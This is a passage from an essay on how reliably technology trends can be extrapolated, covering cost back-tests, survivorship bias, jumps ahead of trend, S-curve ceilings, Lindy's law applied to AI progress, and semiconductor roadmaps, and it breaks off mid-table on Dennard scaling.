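Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They estimated each technology's drift from only the five yearly changes before each forecast, which is a poor way to forecast but leaves more years to test on. They made 8,212 forecasts this way and used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon much as $\tau + \tau^2/m$ predicts, which is a success for such a simple model given technologies as different as beer, transistors and polyester. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond explain the excess by supposing that a fraction of each year's shock repeats the next year. A fraction of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. In the worked example, it raises one standard deviation from 0.58 to about 0.78,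 which is equivalent to nearly eight years.

This correction is less well supported than the rest of the model. When Farmer and Lafond estimated the carry-over from each technology's own record and averaged the results, they got 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too small to explain the errors. They chose 0.63 because it reproduced the observed errors, so its fit is partly guaranteed. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, since most of the records are only 15 or 20 years long. A forecaster should still use the wider range, because it matches how wrong the forecasts were.

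The back-test also showed that longer records gave better forecasts. Errors shrank as the record length $m$ rose from 4 to 16, about as much as they should if each technology had one stable rate of improvement. If rates had often shifted, old data would have been misleading and a short, recent record would have given better forecasts. At long horizons, costs tended to end up above the forecast, meaning that progress was slightly slower than the trend. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was evidence of it beyond that, though from fewer technologies. If a trend puts an arrival 15 or 20 years away, this is a mild reason to expect it later.

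Lafond and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 of these technologies. The variance of the error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2 + s^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise left over after allowing for production, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average yearly growth of log cumulative production in the past and over the forecast period, and $s^2$ is the variance of its past growth. If production grows at one steady rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. If production jumped about in the past, $s^2$ is large and the forecast improves, because the forecaster has seen how cost responds to different rates of production. If production is going to grow twice as fast as before, the slope part quadruples. In the worked example this raises one standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.82, so Wright's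 law is least certain in the case where a government most wants to use it, a sudden large increase in production.

The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, but this may be because it used the true production figures. Other researchers disagree about which law is better. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior, and work by Christopher Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

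Lafond (2025) reviews a decade of the group's work on these models in *Forecasting technological progress*. The group now forecasts how widely people use a technology as well as what it costs. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fit S-curves to technology adoption and give a validated method with known accuracy. Their 90% range for solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. Wagenvoort (2026) finds in his Oxford thesis that the standard way of fitting S-curves is biased toward ceilings that are too low.

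### What the databases leave out

A technology enters the Performance Curve Database only if somebody recorded its cost for years and published the figures. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, in a unit whose meaning stayed the same. This excludes products that their makers abandoned after four years and products that never reached the market. Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have "a strong sample bias" because they come from experience curves that earlier authors had chosen to publish.

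Farmer and Lafond's filter adds another bias. They removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and maize. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. In the 1960s many people expected nuclear power to become cheap, but its cost rose by about 13% a year over the 20 years in the database. The filter would probably also have removed any technology that improved for a decade and then got worse for a decade, which is the kind of failure that someone relying on a trend most needs to know about.

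The sample is also narrow. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics and metals. Many of the chemical records stop in 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book they come from. The first oil shock came a year later and sharply raised the cost of making plastics and other petrochemicals, so tests on these records miss its effects.

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their choice of technologies mattered by repeating the test on 10,000 random halves of the set. The errors grew in the same way, so the result doesn't depend on a few products. But every half came from the same surviving technologies, so we can't tell from this check how the forecasts would have done on technologies missing from the data. The 6,391 forecasts also aren't independent, because they come from only 53 price histories. For example, forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 of the same price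 in 1990 share most of their data.

One flaw in the data makes the forecasts look worse than they should. A 1970 television set is a different product from a 1950 one, and a price series that ignores the difference contains noise unrelated to the technology's progress. Farmer and Lafond therefore think better data would improve the forecasts, which is probably true for products already on sale. For a technology that nobody has sold yet, survivorship bias is the bigger problem, and the formula's range is likely to be too narrow.

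The back-tests also mix forecasts made when engineers had a technical path with forecasts made when they had none. The transistor forecasts must include many made before anyone knew how to achieve the improvement. Most of the chemical forecasts probably concern bigger plants and better catalysts, which engineers at the time could have described. The measured error averages over both kinds, so these back-tests would not show whether forecasts without a path do worse.

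### Performance moves in steps

The back-tests cover cost, usually averaged over an industry and a year. Many arrival forecasts concern performance instead, particularly the best anyone has achieved. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied this with 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of the electronic component distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they measured the level that only the top 1% of each year's products reached, and tracked the highest value it had reached to date.

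One study counted a rise of more than 26% between successive observations as a substantial advance. In the 29 capabilities it examined closely, 78% of the runs of advances lasted a single year. Over the three years starting with an advance, the first year brought 79% of the total gain on average. That share is partly a result of how the windows were chosen, since each begins with a year that had already passed the 26% mark and would stand out even if progress were merely noisy. Even so, a component's best performance often barely changes and then improves a lot at once. A straight line on a logarithmic graph can describe the average pace of such a technology quite well and still give the wrong year for reaching any particular level.

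M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances across 204 capabilities. One set of models used only the frontier's past. Another added 20 measures of the market below the frontier, such as the spread of products on sale and competition between manufacturers, but these did not improve the forecasts. As in the cost back-tests, forecasts from a trend's own history were hard to improve on, at least with data that researchers can easily collect. The study also gives a reason to distinguish reaching a threshold from arrival. In the typical capability, only about 1.5% of products on sale came within a quarter of the frontier, so the best component had reached a given level long before most buyers were using anything like it.

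### Jumps ahead of the trend

A single advance can put a technology decades ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for past cases of this to judge how likely AI was to make a sudden jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

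The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so the trend now predicts 610. A new record of 800 would be 190 units above the trend, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

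Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Requiring that the jump be both large and robust left 12 trends, or 32%, and ten events lay behind all of those jumps. These are some of the biggest leaps on the group's full list:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
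| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. They describe it as a loose upper bound. It also counts a jump anywhere in the period studied for each trend, which ranged from a few years to thousands. The yearly rate is more useful for a forecast of fixed length. It averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend, which implies about a 1% chance of one during a ten-year forecast. The modern rate may be higher, because the average includes early centuries with few records.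 But a forecaster who adds ten or twenty percentage points to allow for a century-sized jump needs a particular reason to expect one.

The size of a jump, measured in years, also depends on how slowly the old trend was moving. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919 at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Ship speeds had been rising so slowly that this was 351 years ahead of the trend. If speeds had been doubling every two years, the same fourfold jump would have been four years ahead.

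The choice of curve matters just as much. The R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, arrived on time on the speed curve that Stine attributed to the Air Force, which combined every kind of vehicle and already bent upwards. It came about 500 years early on the AI Impacts trend for weapons crossing the Atlantic, because the previous record belonged to a propeller aircraft and no earlier rocket could make the trip. Royal Navy warships show eleven jumps in tonnage when the trend is fitted with straight lines or exponentials, and none when it is fitted with a hyperbola. A forecaster with a better curve would therefore have found some of the items in the list less surprising.

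Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, than in measures close to what the product is for, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts found a jump of more than ten years in 13 of 16 trends in product features, and one of more than a hundred years in 11 of them. Only two of its six trends in product performance had a jump, and neither was large. A plausible reason is that few people try hard to push a single feature to its limit, so a rich or determined builder can get far ahead of the trend, as Gustave Eiffel did with his tower. Engineers constantly compete over what customers pay for, so they make small improvements as these become possible. When nineteenth-century shipping lines competed publicly for the fastest Atlantic crossing, the record improved in small steps, with one jump of ten years.

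Several famous breakthroughs produced no jump of more than ten years of progress. Penicillin caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, and no program caused one in computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and began the modern enthusiasm for deep learning, caused none in that contest's error rate, although the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with. Particle accelerators and telecommunications also had none, though engineers changed methods repeatedly in both fields.

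The back-tests found little sign of extreme surprises in cost, which is compatible with the AI Impacts list because the two measure different things. One aircraft can set a speed record in an afternoon, but an industry's average cost changes only when many factories change. Records also come before a technology is in regular use. The telegraph cable of 1858 failed after about three weeks, and lasting service began only with the cable of 1866. Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919, but regular passenger aeroplane service across the North Atlantic did not begin until 1939. So the 351-year jump in the record brought passenger service forward by far less than 351 years, because it still needed engines, airfields and twenty years of ordinary improvement.

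## Why the end of a trend is hard to see in advance

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that a technology keeps improving at the same average rate forever. Real trends eventually end because they run short of customers, money, materials or physical room. Because of the mathematics of growth, the first signs of slowing usually appear in the data too late to help predict the end.

### The logistic curve

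The simplest S-curve is the logistic. A quantity $y$ that follows it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $k$ is the initial growth rate and $L$ is the ceiling. The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. While $y$ is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As $y$ approaches $L$, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is

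$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the midpoint, when the curve has reached half its ceiling and begins to gain less each year.

Suppose $y$ is now 5. If the ceiling is 100, the bracket is 0.95, so growth has slowed by 5%. If the ceiling is 1,000, it has slowed by 0.5%. For a quantity that started out doubling every two years, the first case means a yearly rise of 0.329 in the natural logarithm and the second a rise of 0.345. The yearly noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules, 0.15, is about ten times the difference. The table follows both curves from a value of 1:

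| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 16 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

Even in year 8, the gap between the two S-curves is smaller than the ordinary noise in one year's data. By year 12 the gap is clear, but the lower curve is then about a year from its midpoint.

The ceiling's effect on an arrival date depends on where the threshold lies. For a logistic curve the waiting time from $P_0$ to a threshold $P^*$ is

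$$t^* = D\left[\log_2\frac{P^*}{P_0} + \log_2\frac{L-P_0}{L-P^*}\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary exponential waiting time, and the second is the delay that the ceiling causes. Take the imaginary artificial kidney, which runs for 30 days now and needs to run for 960. If the ceiling is 1,920 days, the kidney arrives two years late. If the ceiling is 1,000 days, the delay is about nine years, and if it is 900 days, the kidney never reaches 960. So an unknown ceiling mostly creates a risk that the technology won't arrive at all. When the ceiling is several times the threshold, the date the exponential gives is nearly right.

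A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls slightly from the start, so three perfect measurements would in principle be enough to find its ceiling. Other S-curves show no early slowing. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes one that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and then starts to bend. No data from before that point, however precise, would reveal the ceiling. The paper also reports a simulation of two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New products can behave in the same way if the first buyers are enthusiasts, whose purchases are weak evidence of what everyone else will do.

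### Fitted ceilings

Forecasters fit S-curves to early data because the software is easy to use. According to Sandberg and colleagues, data from before the midpoint give a good estimate of the growth rate and a poor one of the ceiling, and after the midpoint this reverses. Early fits tend to place the midpoint close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice today's value. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow early.

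In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, the mathematical consultant John Cook tested logistic fitting on 16 noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1. The fitting program found no answer when the data stopped at or before the midpoint, and it gave ceilings from 0.83 to 1.70 when the data reached about 88% of the ceiling. This was a hard test, because the noise was larger than most of the early values. Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar test with five early points and got an average ceiling of 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value of 1, so knowing the growth rate may have helped less than these averages suggest.

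Forecasts of oil production went wrong despite plentiful data. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but shale drilling took it past that record in 2018. World production kept rising despite repeated forecasts of a peak, even though the amount of oil in the ground is finite. In July 2020 a paper based on a logistic curve predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, and the true number had passed ten times that by the following year. Astral Codex Ten also cites the United Nations' birth-rate projections, which kept showing an imminent levelling-off in countries where the rate went on falling, and a 2026 paper that fitted an S-curve to AI time horizons shortly before a new model exceeded it. These examples were all chosen because the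 forecasts failed, so they don't show how often predictions of an early ceiling turn out right.

In simulations, S-curves fitted to early data put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, generated artificial adoption curves with a known ceiling, added noise, cut each one short and fitted an S-curve to what remained. When the data reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was only 40% of it, and the middle half of the fits lay between 20% and 55%. The fits also put the midpoint seven years ahead when it was ten years away. The bias faded only when the data reached somewhere between 30% and 40% of the true ceiling. Another common method, fitting the raw values directly, had a better median of 70%, but the middle half of its fits ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it.

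The fits got the growth rate and the noise about right throughout, and Wagenvoort uses these to correct the ceiling. He fits the real data, then generates many artificial curves with the same growth rate and noise and a ceiling he chooses. He cuts these curves off at different stages, fits them, and records what fraction of the true ceiling the fits typically find at each stage. He uses the fitted distance to the midpoint to judge which stage the real data match. If fits at that stage typically find 40% of the true ceiling, he divides the ceiling estimated from the real data by 0.4. In his simulations, this removed most of the bias at the 5% stage, though the middle half of the corrected estimates still ranged from 60% to 125% of the true ceiling.

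The correction works only if the forecaster knows what kind of S-curve and what kind of noise produced the data. It also gets worse as noise rises. His main simulations used a noise level of 0.1, and performance had already suffered at 0.2. He then applied the correction to solar capacity data with an estimated noise level of 0.52 and to electric car series only 15 years long, so he offers those forecasts as illustrations. According to Sandberg and colleagues, Modis (2007) gives the simpler advice to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. Modis also holds that an S-curve is justified only for something that multiplies within a limited space, as a species does. Buyers who copy each other fit that description, but a performance figure such as the efficiency of an engine does not obviously fit it.

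### Envelope curves

A correct ceiling for one technology may still be the wrong ceiling for the job it does, because another technology can take over that job. Forecasters in the 1960s, including Robert Ayres, dealt with this by drawing envelope curves. Hetman explains the procedure in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research group. The forecaster plots a separate S-curve for each technology that has served the same purpose, then draws a line along the top that touches every curve. Each technology's curve flattens, but the envelope is often a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

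How fast an envelope rises depends on how much higher each new ceiling is and how often a new technology takes over. Suppose each technology has ten times the ceiling of the last and follows it by 6.6 years. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so the envelope doubles every two years. If the next technology comes five years late, the envelope is nearly flat for about five years, because the old technology is close to its ceiling and engineers can improve it only slightly.

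This changes how much evidence a long record contains. Forty years of such a trend may look like forty yearly confirmations, but it includes only about six changeovers. Suppose that all six came on time, that each had the same independent chance of doing so, and that the forecaster began by thinking every value of that chance equally likely. After $n$ successes, the probability that the next $m$ also come on time is

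$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

A forecast that needs one more technology then has a probability of 7/8, and one that needs three has 7/10.

Like the Air Force's speed curve, an extended envelope relies on a successor that nobody has named. According to Hetman, the method's main use is to allow for unknown technologies. It assumes that technical change has a kind of inertia and that each new system takes over before the old one is exhausted. Hetman expected the envelope to flatten in the long run. He also observed that most forecasters rated the method highly, although the same few examples had recurred in the literature for a decade.

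Sometimes a trend ends because no new method arrives to continue it. Blacksmiths made nails by hand until machines began cutting them from iron plate, and manufacturers later switched to steel wire. The price, after inflation, fell by about 90% between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. Nobody has since found a fourth method that is much cheaper, and the price has gone up. A forecaster in 1930 would have seen well over a century of improvement and two changes of method.

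### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's rule for a trend that nobody understands is to expect it to last about as long as it already has. This rule is called Lindy's law. J. Richard Gott derived a formula for it, and Caves (2000) explains and criticizes his argument in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

Suppose a trend is $T$ years old and will last another $R$. The share of its life already over is $T/(T+R)$. If the forecaster happened upon the trend at a random moment, that share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $t$ more years exactly when the share is no more than $T/(T+t)$, so

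$$P(\text{lasts at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The probability is one half when $t = T$. Gott tried this reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and estimated a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

Alexander's May 2026 estimate of a 22% chance that AI progress breaks from its trend within two years follows from the formula, which gives a seven-year-old trend a probability of 7/9, or 78%, of lasting two more years. He also wrote in Astral Codex Ten that such a trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the probability of lasting much longer falls so slowly. The 22% also includes the chance that the trend speeds up, so the chance of a slowdown is lower.

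### Objections to Lindy's law and the replies

Caves shows that the formula cannot be universal. It gives a woman turning 50 an even chance of reaching 100. Suppose a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill his room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and sees that 20 minutes have passed. The formula gives him a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, when he has exactly ten. For an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15, it gives a 20% chance of surviving another hour. The true chance is 5%, because the atom's age doesn't affect how much longer it will last. Caves explains that probability theory requires the forecaster to start with some belief about how long such things last, and that learning a thing's age only rules out shorter lifetimes.

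Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, puts the same point in terms of the hazard rate, the chance per year that something ends given that it has survived so far. The hazard rate rises with age for people, stays constant for radioactive atoms and falls with age for anything whose lifetime follows a Pareto distribution. Alexander assumed a Pareto distribution for AI, which gives a seven-year-old trend a hazard rate of one seventh per year. Technology trends may not behave like this, and Alexander himself wondered what the assumption meant for AI.

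The best reply is that the trends themselves need not follow a Pareto distribution. Suppose that a trend has the same chance of breaking every year, as an atom does, but the forecaster has no idea what that chance is. If $h$ is the unknown hazard rate and every value seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of lasting $t$ more years after surviving $T$ is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-h(T+t)}\,dh}{\int_0^\infty e^{-hT}\,dh} = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

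This is Lindy's law again, without assuming a random moment of arrival. Long survival is evidence that the hazard rate is low. Toby Ord, in *The Lindy effect* (2023), similarly concludes that the rule is a good starting estimate when age is the only relevant information, or when the hazard rate changes slowly and the forecaster is unsure what it is.

The exact number still depends on the starting belief. If the forecaster thinks high hazard rates are more or less likely than low ones, the formula becomes $(T/(T+t))^c$ for some $c$ other than 1. With $c = 2$, the chance that Alexander's AI trend breaks within two years is 40%, and with $c = 0.5$ it is 12%. A forecaster could determine $c$ from records of many past trends, including the ones that ended, but not from the back-test data, because Farmer and Lafond removed technologies that had not clearly improved.

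The starting date is a further problem. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI and calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The rule counts from the last time the trend changed, so the answer depends on what counts as a change:

| Start of the AI trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when AlexNet won its contest | 14 years | 13% |
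| 2017, Alexander's alternative | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his choice | 7 years | 22% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 55% |

Picking any of the first three dates gives much the same estimate. The estimate is very different if models trained to reason before they answer began a new trend. The formula can't be used to determine whether they did, so the forecaster has to decide by studying how AI improves, even though the rule was supposed to work without that knowledge.

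Everyone in this dispute agrees that knowledge of causes should override the Lindy rule. A mortality table, for example, is a better guide to how long a woman of fifty will live. The harder question is how to use partial knowledge, such as knowing how many data centres companies are building but not why larger models work better. Ord expects the Lindy estimate to become less accurate relative to other methods as such information comes in. Alexander argues that people who say AI will never reach some worrying level should either produce a model of what will stop it or accept the Lindy estimate.

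Forecasters who predict an early stop need a better reason than that all exponentials end. But distant forecasts are also doubtful. A rule that uses a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last gives the AI trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more years from May 2026. A forecaster who knows only the trend's age should therefore think that a threshold the trend would reach in ten years will probably arrive at some other date, or never.

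### Ceilings that can be calculated

Some ceilings come from outside the data, and then forecasting becomes much easier. If $L$ is known, the logistic equation turns into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{y}{L-y} = k(t-t_0)$$

If a trend follows a logistic curve and its ceiling is known, a forecaster needs only the slope and the midpoint, which a handful of early points can give. Some ceilings are known in advance, such as the share of households with a telephone, which cannot exceed 100%. Theory can also predict the point at which an epidemic starts to shrink. In a population that mixes at random, this happens once a fraction $1 - 1/R_0$ of people have had the disease, where $R_0$ is the number of people each case infects at first. In a country of 60 million, that is 30 million people if $R_0$ is 2 and 45 million if it is 4. Even with this uncertainty in $R_0$, the estimates differ by a factor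 of only 1.5, far less than the ceilings that come from fitting early curves.

Physics sets limits of this kind for some technologies, but progress may stop far below them. A chart in Hetman's report fits a logistic curve to the speed of American combat aircraft, with orbital velocity as the ceiling. The jet speed record has stood at an eighth of that velocity since 1976 because cost stopped the trend.

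Silicon solar cells are close to their theoretical limit. William Shockley and Hans Queisser showed in 1961 how to calculate the largest share of sunlight that a cell made from one semiconductor can turn into electricity. For silicon it is about 29%, and the best laboratory cells have reached about 28%. We therefore know, without fitting a curve, that ordinary silicon cells will never reach 35%. But this limit applies only to single-material cells. Stacking a second material on top of the silicon raises the limit to about 45%, and the best of these cells have already passed 34%.

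## Semiconductor roadmaps that marked what nobody knew how to do

From 1992 to 2016, chipmakers published joint forecasts of their progress, and by 1999 they were marking in red the figures that nobody knew how to reach. Few industries have left such a direct record of what happens when forecasters extend a trend past the known technical path. The trend, Moore's law, goes back to a 1965 magazine article.

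### Moore's line and how he corrected it

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore argued that putting more components on a chip spreads the price of its silicon and package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. So at any time, a certain number of components per chip makes each one cheapest. Moore put that number at 50, noted that it had been doubling about every year, and saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years. He therefore projected 65,000 components per chip in 1975.

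Moore's 1965 forecast rested on little evidence. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five data points, from 1959 to 1964. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore wrote that he "just extrapolated this line" for another decade. The Lindy rule would have given a six-year-old trend a 38% chance of lasting that long. The trend very nearly did, since the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years instead of ten. A stricter count, limited to chips in general use, gives about seven, or one every 17 months.

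But when Moore made his forecast, the most famous successful extrapolation in technology, engineers knew more or less what to do. He calculated that the manufacturing precision of 1965 already allowed 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in a quarter of a square inch. He wrote that makers could reduce flaws as far as was economically worthwhile, and that "it is not even necessary to do any fundamental research". He also dealt with heat, arguing that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area.

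Mollick (2006) writes in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the last point on the 1965 graph was a Fairchild product not yet on sale. Moore thought his position put him a year or two ahead of most people.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly removing wasted space between components. He thought chip area and line width would keep improving at their old rates, but little wasted space was left, so he expected cleverness to add only another factor of four. Without cleverness, the 640-fold growth over 16 years would have been a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by 1980.

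Moore correctly predicted the rate but not how it would come about. He expected charge-coupled devices, a dense new kind of memory chip, to use up the last of the wasted space on chips over the next five years. According to Mollick, they failed as memories because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown came almost at once and chips held fewer components than Moore had forecast. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months.

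Splitting a trend into its causes can reveal a coming slowdown that a fitted curve would miss. Moore could see that one of three causes was nearly exhausted while the total was still rising at its old rate.

The early curve is smooth partly because of which chips Moore plotted. His 1975 graph has none from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find any from those years that came close to what factories could make, and the others would have fallen below the line. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in two widely read magazine articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, and Mollick thinks these articles did much to create the popular belief in an exact law.

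### How the roadmaps worked

The American industry wrote its first full roadmap at a workshop in Texas in November 1992, with Moore as general chair. About 200 people from companies, universities and government listed what each part of a chip factory would have to achieve in each generation up to 2007. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, describes the group's 1994 revision, which assumed that complexity would go on quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the planners kept the trend because nobody could get agreement on a rule for slowing it.

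This assumption was too cautious about feature size. The 1994 roadmap scheduled lines of 180 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for 2001 and 100 for 2007. Chipmakers reached 130 in 2001 and 65 in 2007, about three years early both times. But the planners were much too optimistic about chip area. The 1992 roadmap had logic chips growing from 250 to 1,250 square millimetres by 2007, while the planners of 2007 allowed only 310 even for high-performance chips, because customers would not pay more per chip. So larger chips, the second of Moore's three causes of growth, could also add little more, and nearly all further growth had to come from finer lines.

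In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join their roadmap. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), known as the ITRS, was the work of 839 experts. Its main tables have a row for each requirement, such as the thickness of an insulating layer, and a column for each year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. A white cell means that manufacturers have a solution and are refining it, a yellow cell means that they know of one, and a red cell means that nobody knows of one that factories could use. The planners called the point where the red cells began the "Red Brick Wall".

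A top-level committee set the headline figures, largely by extending past trends. It did so partly for business reasons, since the specialist groups below it tended to be conservative about their own fields. Kahng writes in *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks* that planners might also ask suppliers for something a year before the industry needed it, to be safe. The figures were therefore partly forecasts and partly demands.

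The ITRS editors warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as sure to happen. They also admitted that red cells covered two different beliefs. The experts expected somebody to reach some of the red figures eventually, perhaps late. They expected nobody ever to reach the others, because a workaround would make them unnecessary or because progress would end. Readers could not tell from the colour which of the two the experts expected.

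### The wall that moved closer

In 1999 the planners feared that the wall could stop progress by 2005. Two years later they thought the industry could reach it as early as 2003. Both editions put the wall at lines of about 100 nanometres, and the date came earlier because the industry had sped up. Kahng lists the areas where the wall stood: the alignment of one layer with the next, control over line width, the insulator inside the transistor, and the insulator between wires.

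Chipmakers passed 100 nanometres on schedule. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) allows a comparison between what the planners of 2001 expected for 2007 and what they found when they got there:

| Measure | 2001 | Forecast in 2001 for 2007 | Figure given in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line width in memory chips | 130 nm | 65 nm | 65 nm |
| Power limit, fastest processors | 130 W | 190 W | 189 W |
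| Supply voltage, fastest processors | 1.1 V | 0.7 V | 1.1 V |
| Clock frequency | 1.7 GHz | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |

The line width forecast was exactly right, though it was made six years ahead, when nobody knew how to make lines that narrow. The voltage had not changed, and clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes per second, fell well short of the forecast. The 4.7 GHz figure makes the forecast look better than it was, because only an IBM server chip ran that fast in 2007. Ordinary PC processors ran at about 3 GHz.

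### The gate insulator, solved two years late

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate attracts electrons into the silicon below, which lets current flow. A thin insulating layer, which for decades was silicon dioxide, separates the gate from the silicon. As transistors shrank, this layer had to get thinner for the gate to keep control of the current. By 2001 it was less than 2 nanometres thick, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling. At a symposium that year, recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments described an experimental Intel transistor whose oxide was 0.8 nanometres thick, less than three layers of atoms.

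Engineers did know of a possible escape. The gate's grip depends on its capacitance, which rises with the insulator's dielectric constant κ and falls with its thickness. A layer of thickness $t$ therefore works as well as silicon dioxide, whose κ is 3.9, of thickness

$$t_{eq} = t \cdot \frac{3.9}{\kappa}$$

A 4-nanometre layer of a material with a κ of 20 has the same capacitance as about 0.8 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and far less current tunnels through it because tunnelling falls exponentially with physical thickness. But Doering said nobody yet knew whether any such material would be as reliable as silicon dioxide. The silicon gate would also have to be replaced, since its drawbacks would cancel the gain.

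The 2001 ITRS projected that chips would need a new gate insulator around 2005. Intel began selling processors with hafnium-based insulators and metal gates in 2007. Until then, it kept the oxide at about 1.2 nanometres for two generations and sped up its transistors by stretching or squeezing the silicon, which lets charge move more easily. The planners also expected low-power chips to need the new material first, but it first appeared in Intel's mainstream PC processors. They were right about the problem and the solution and about two years early on the date, although no solution had been proven when they wrote.

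By the time of the last edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2015), the new materials were standard and bringing diminishing returns.

### Why clock speeds stopped

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. Their result, Dennard scaling, explains why chips got faster for thirty years without getting hotter. Each switch uses energy proportional to $CV^2$, where $C$ is capacitance and $V$ is voltage, and power is that energy times the clock frequency. The table shows one generation, in which dimensions shrink to about 0.7 times their previous size.

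| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
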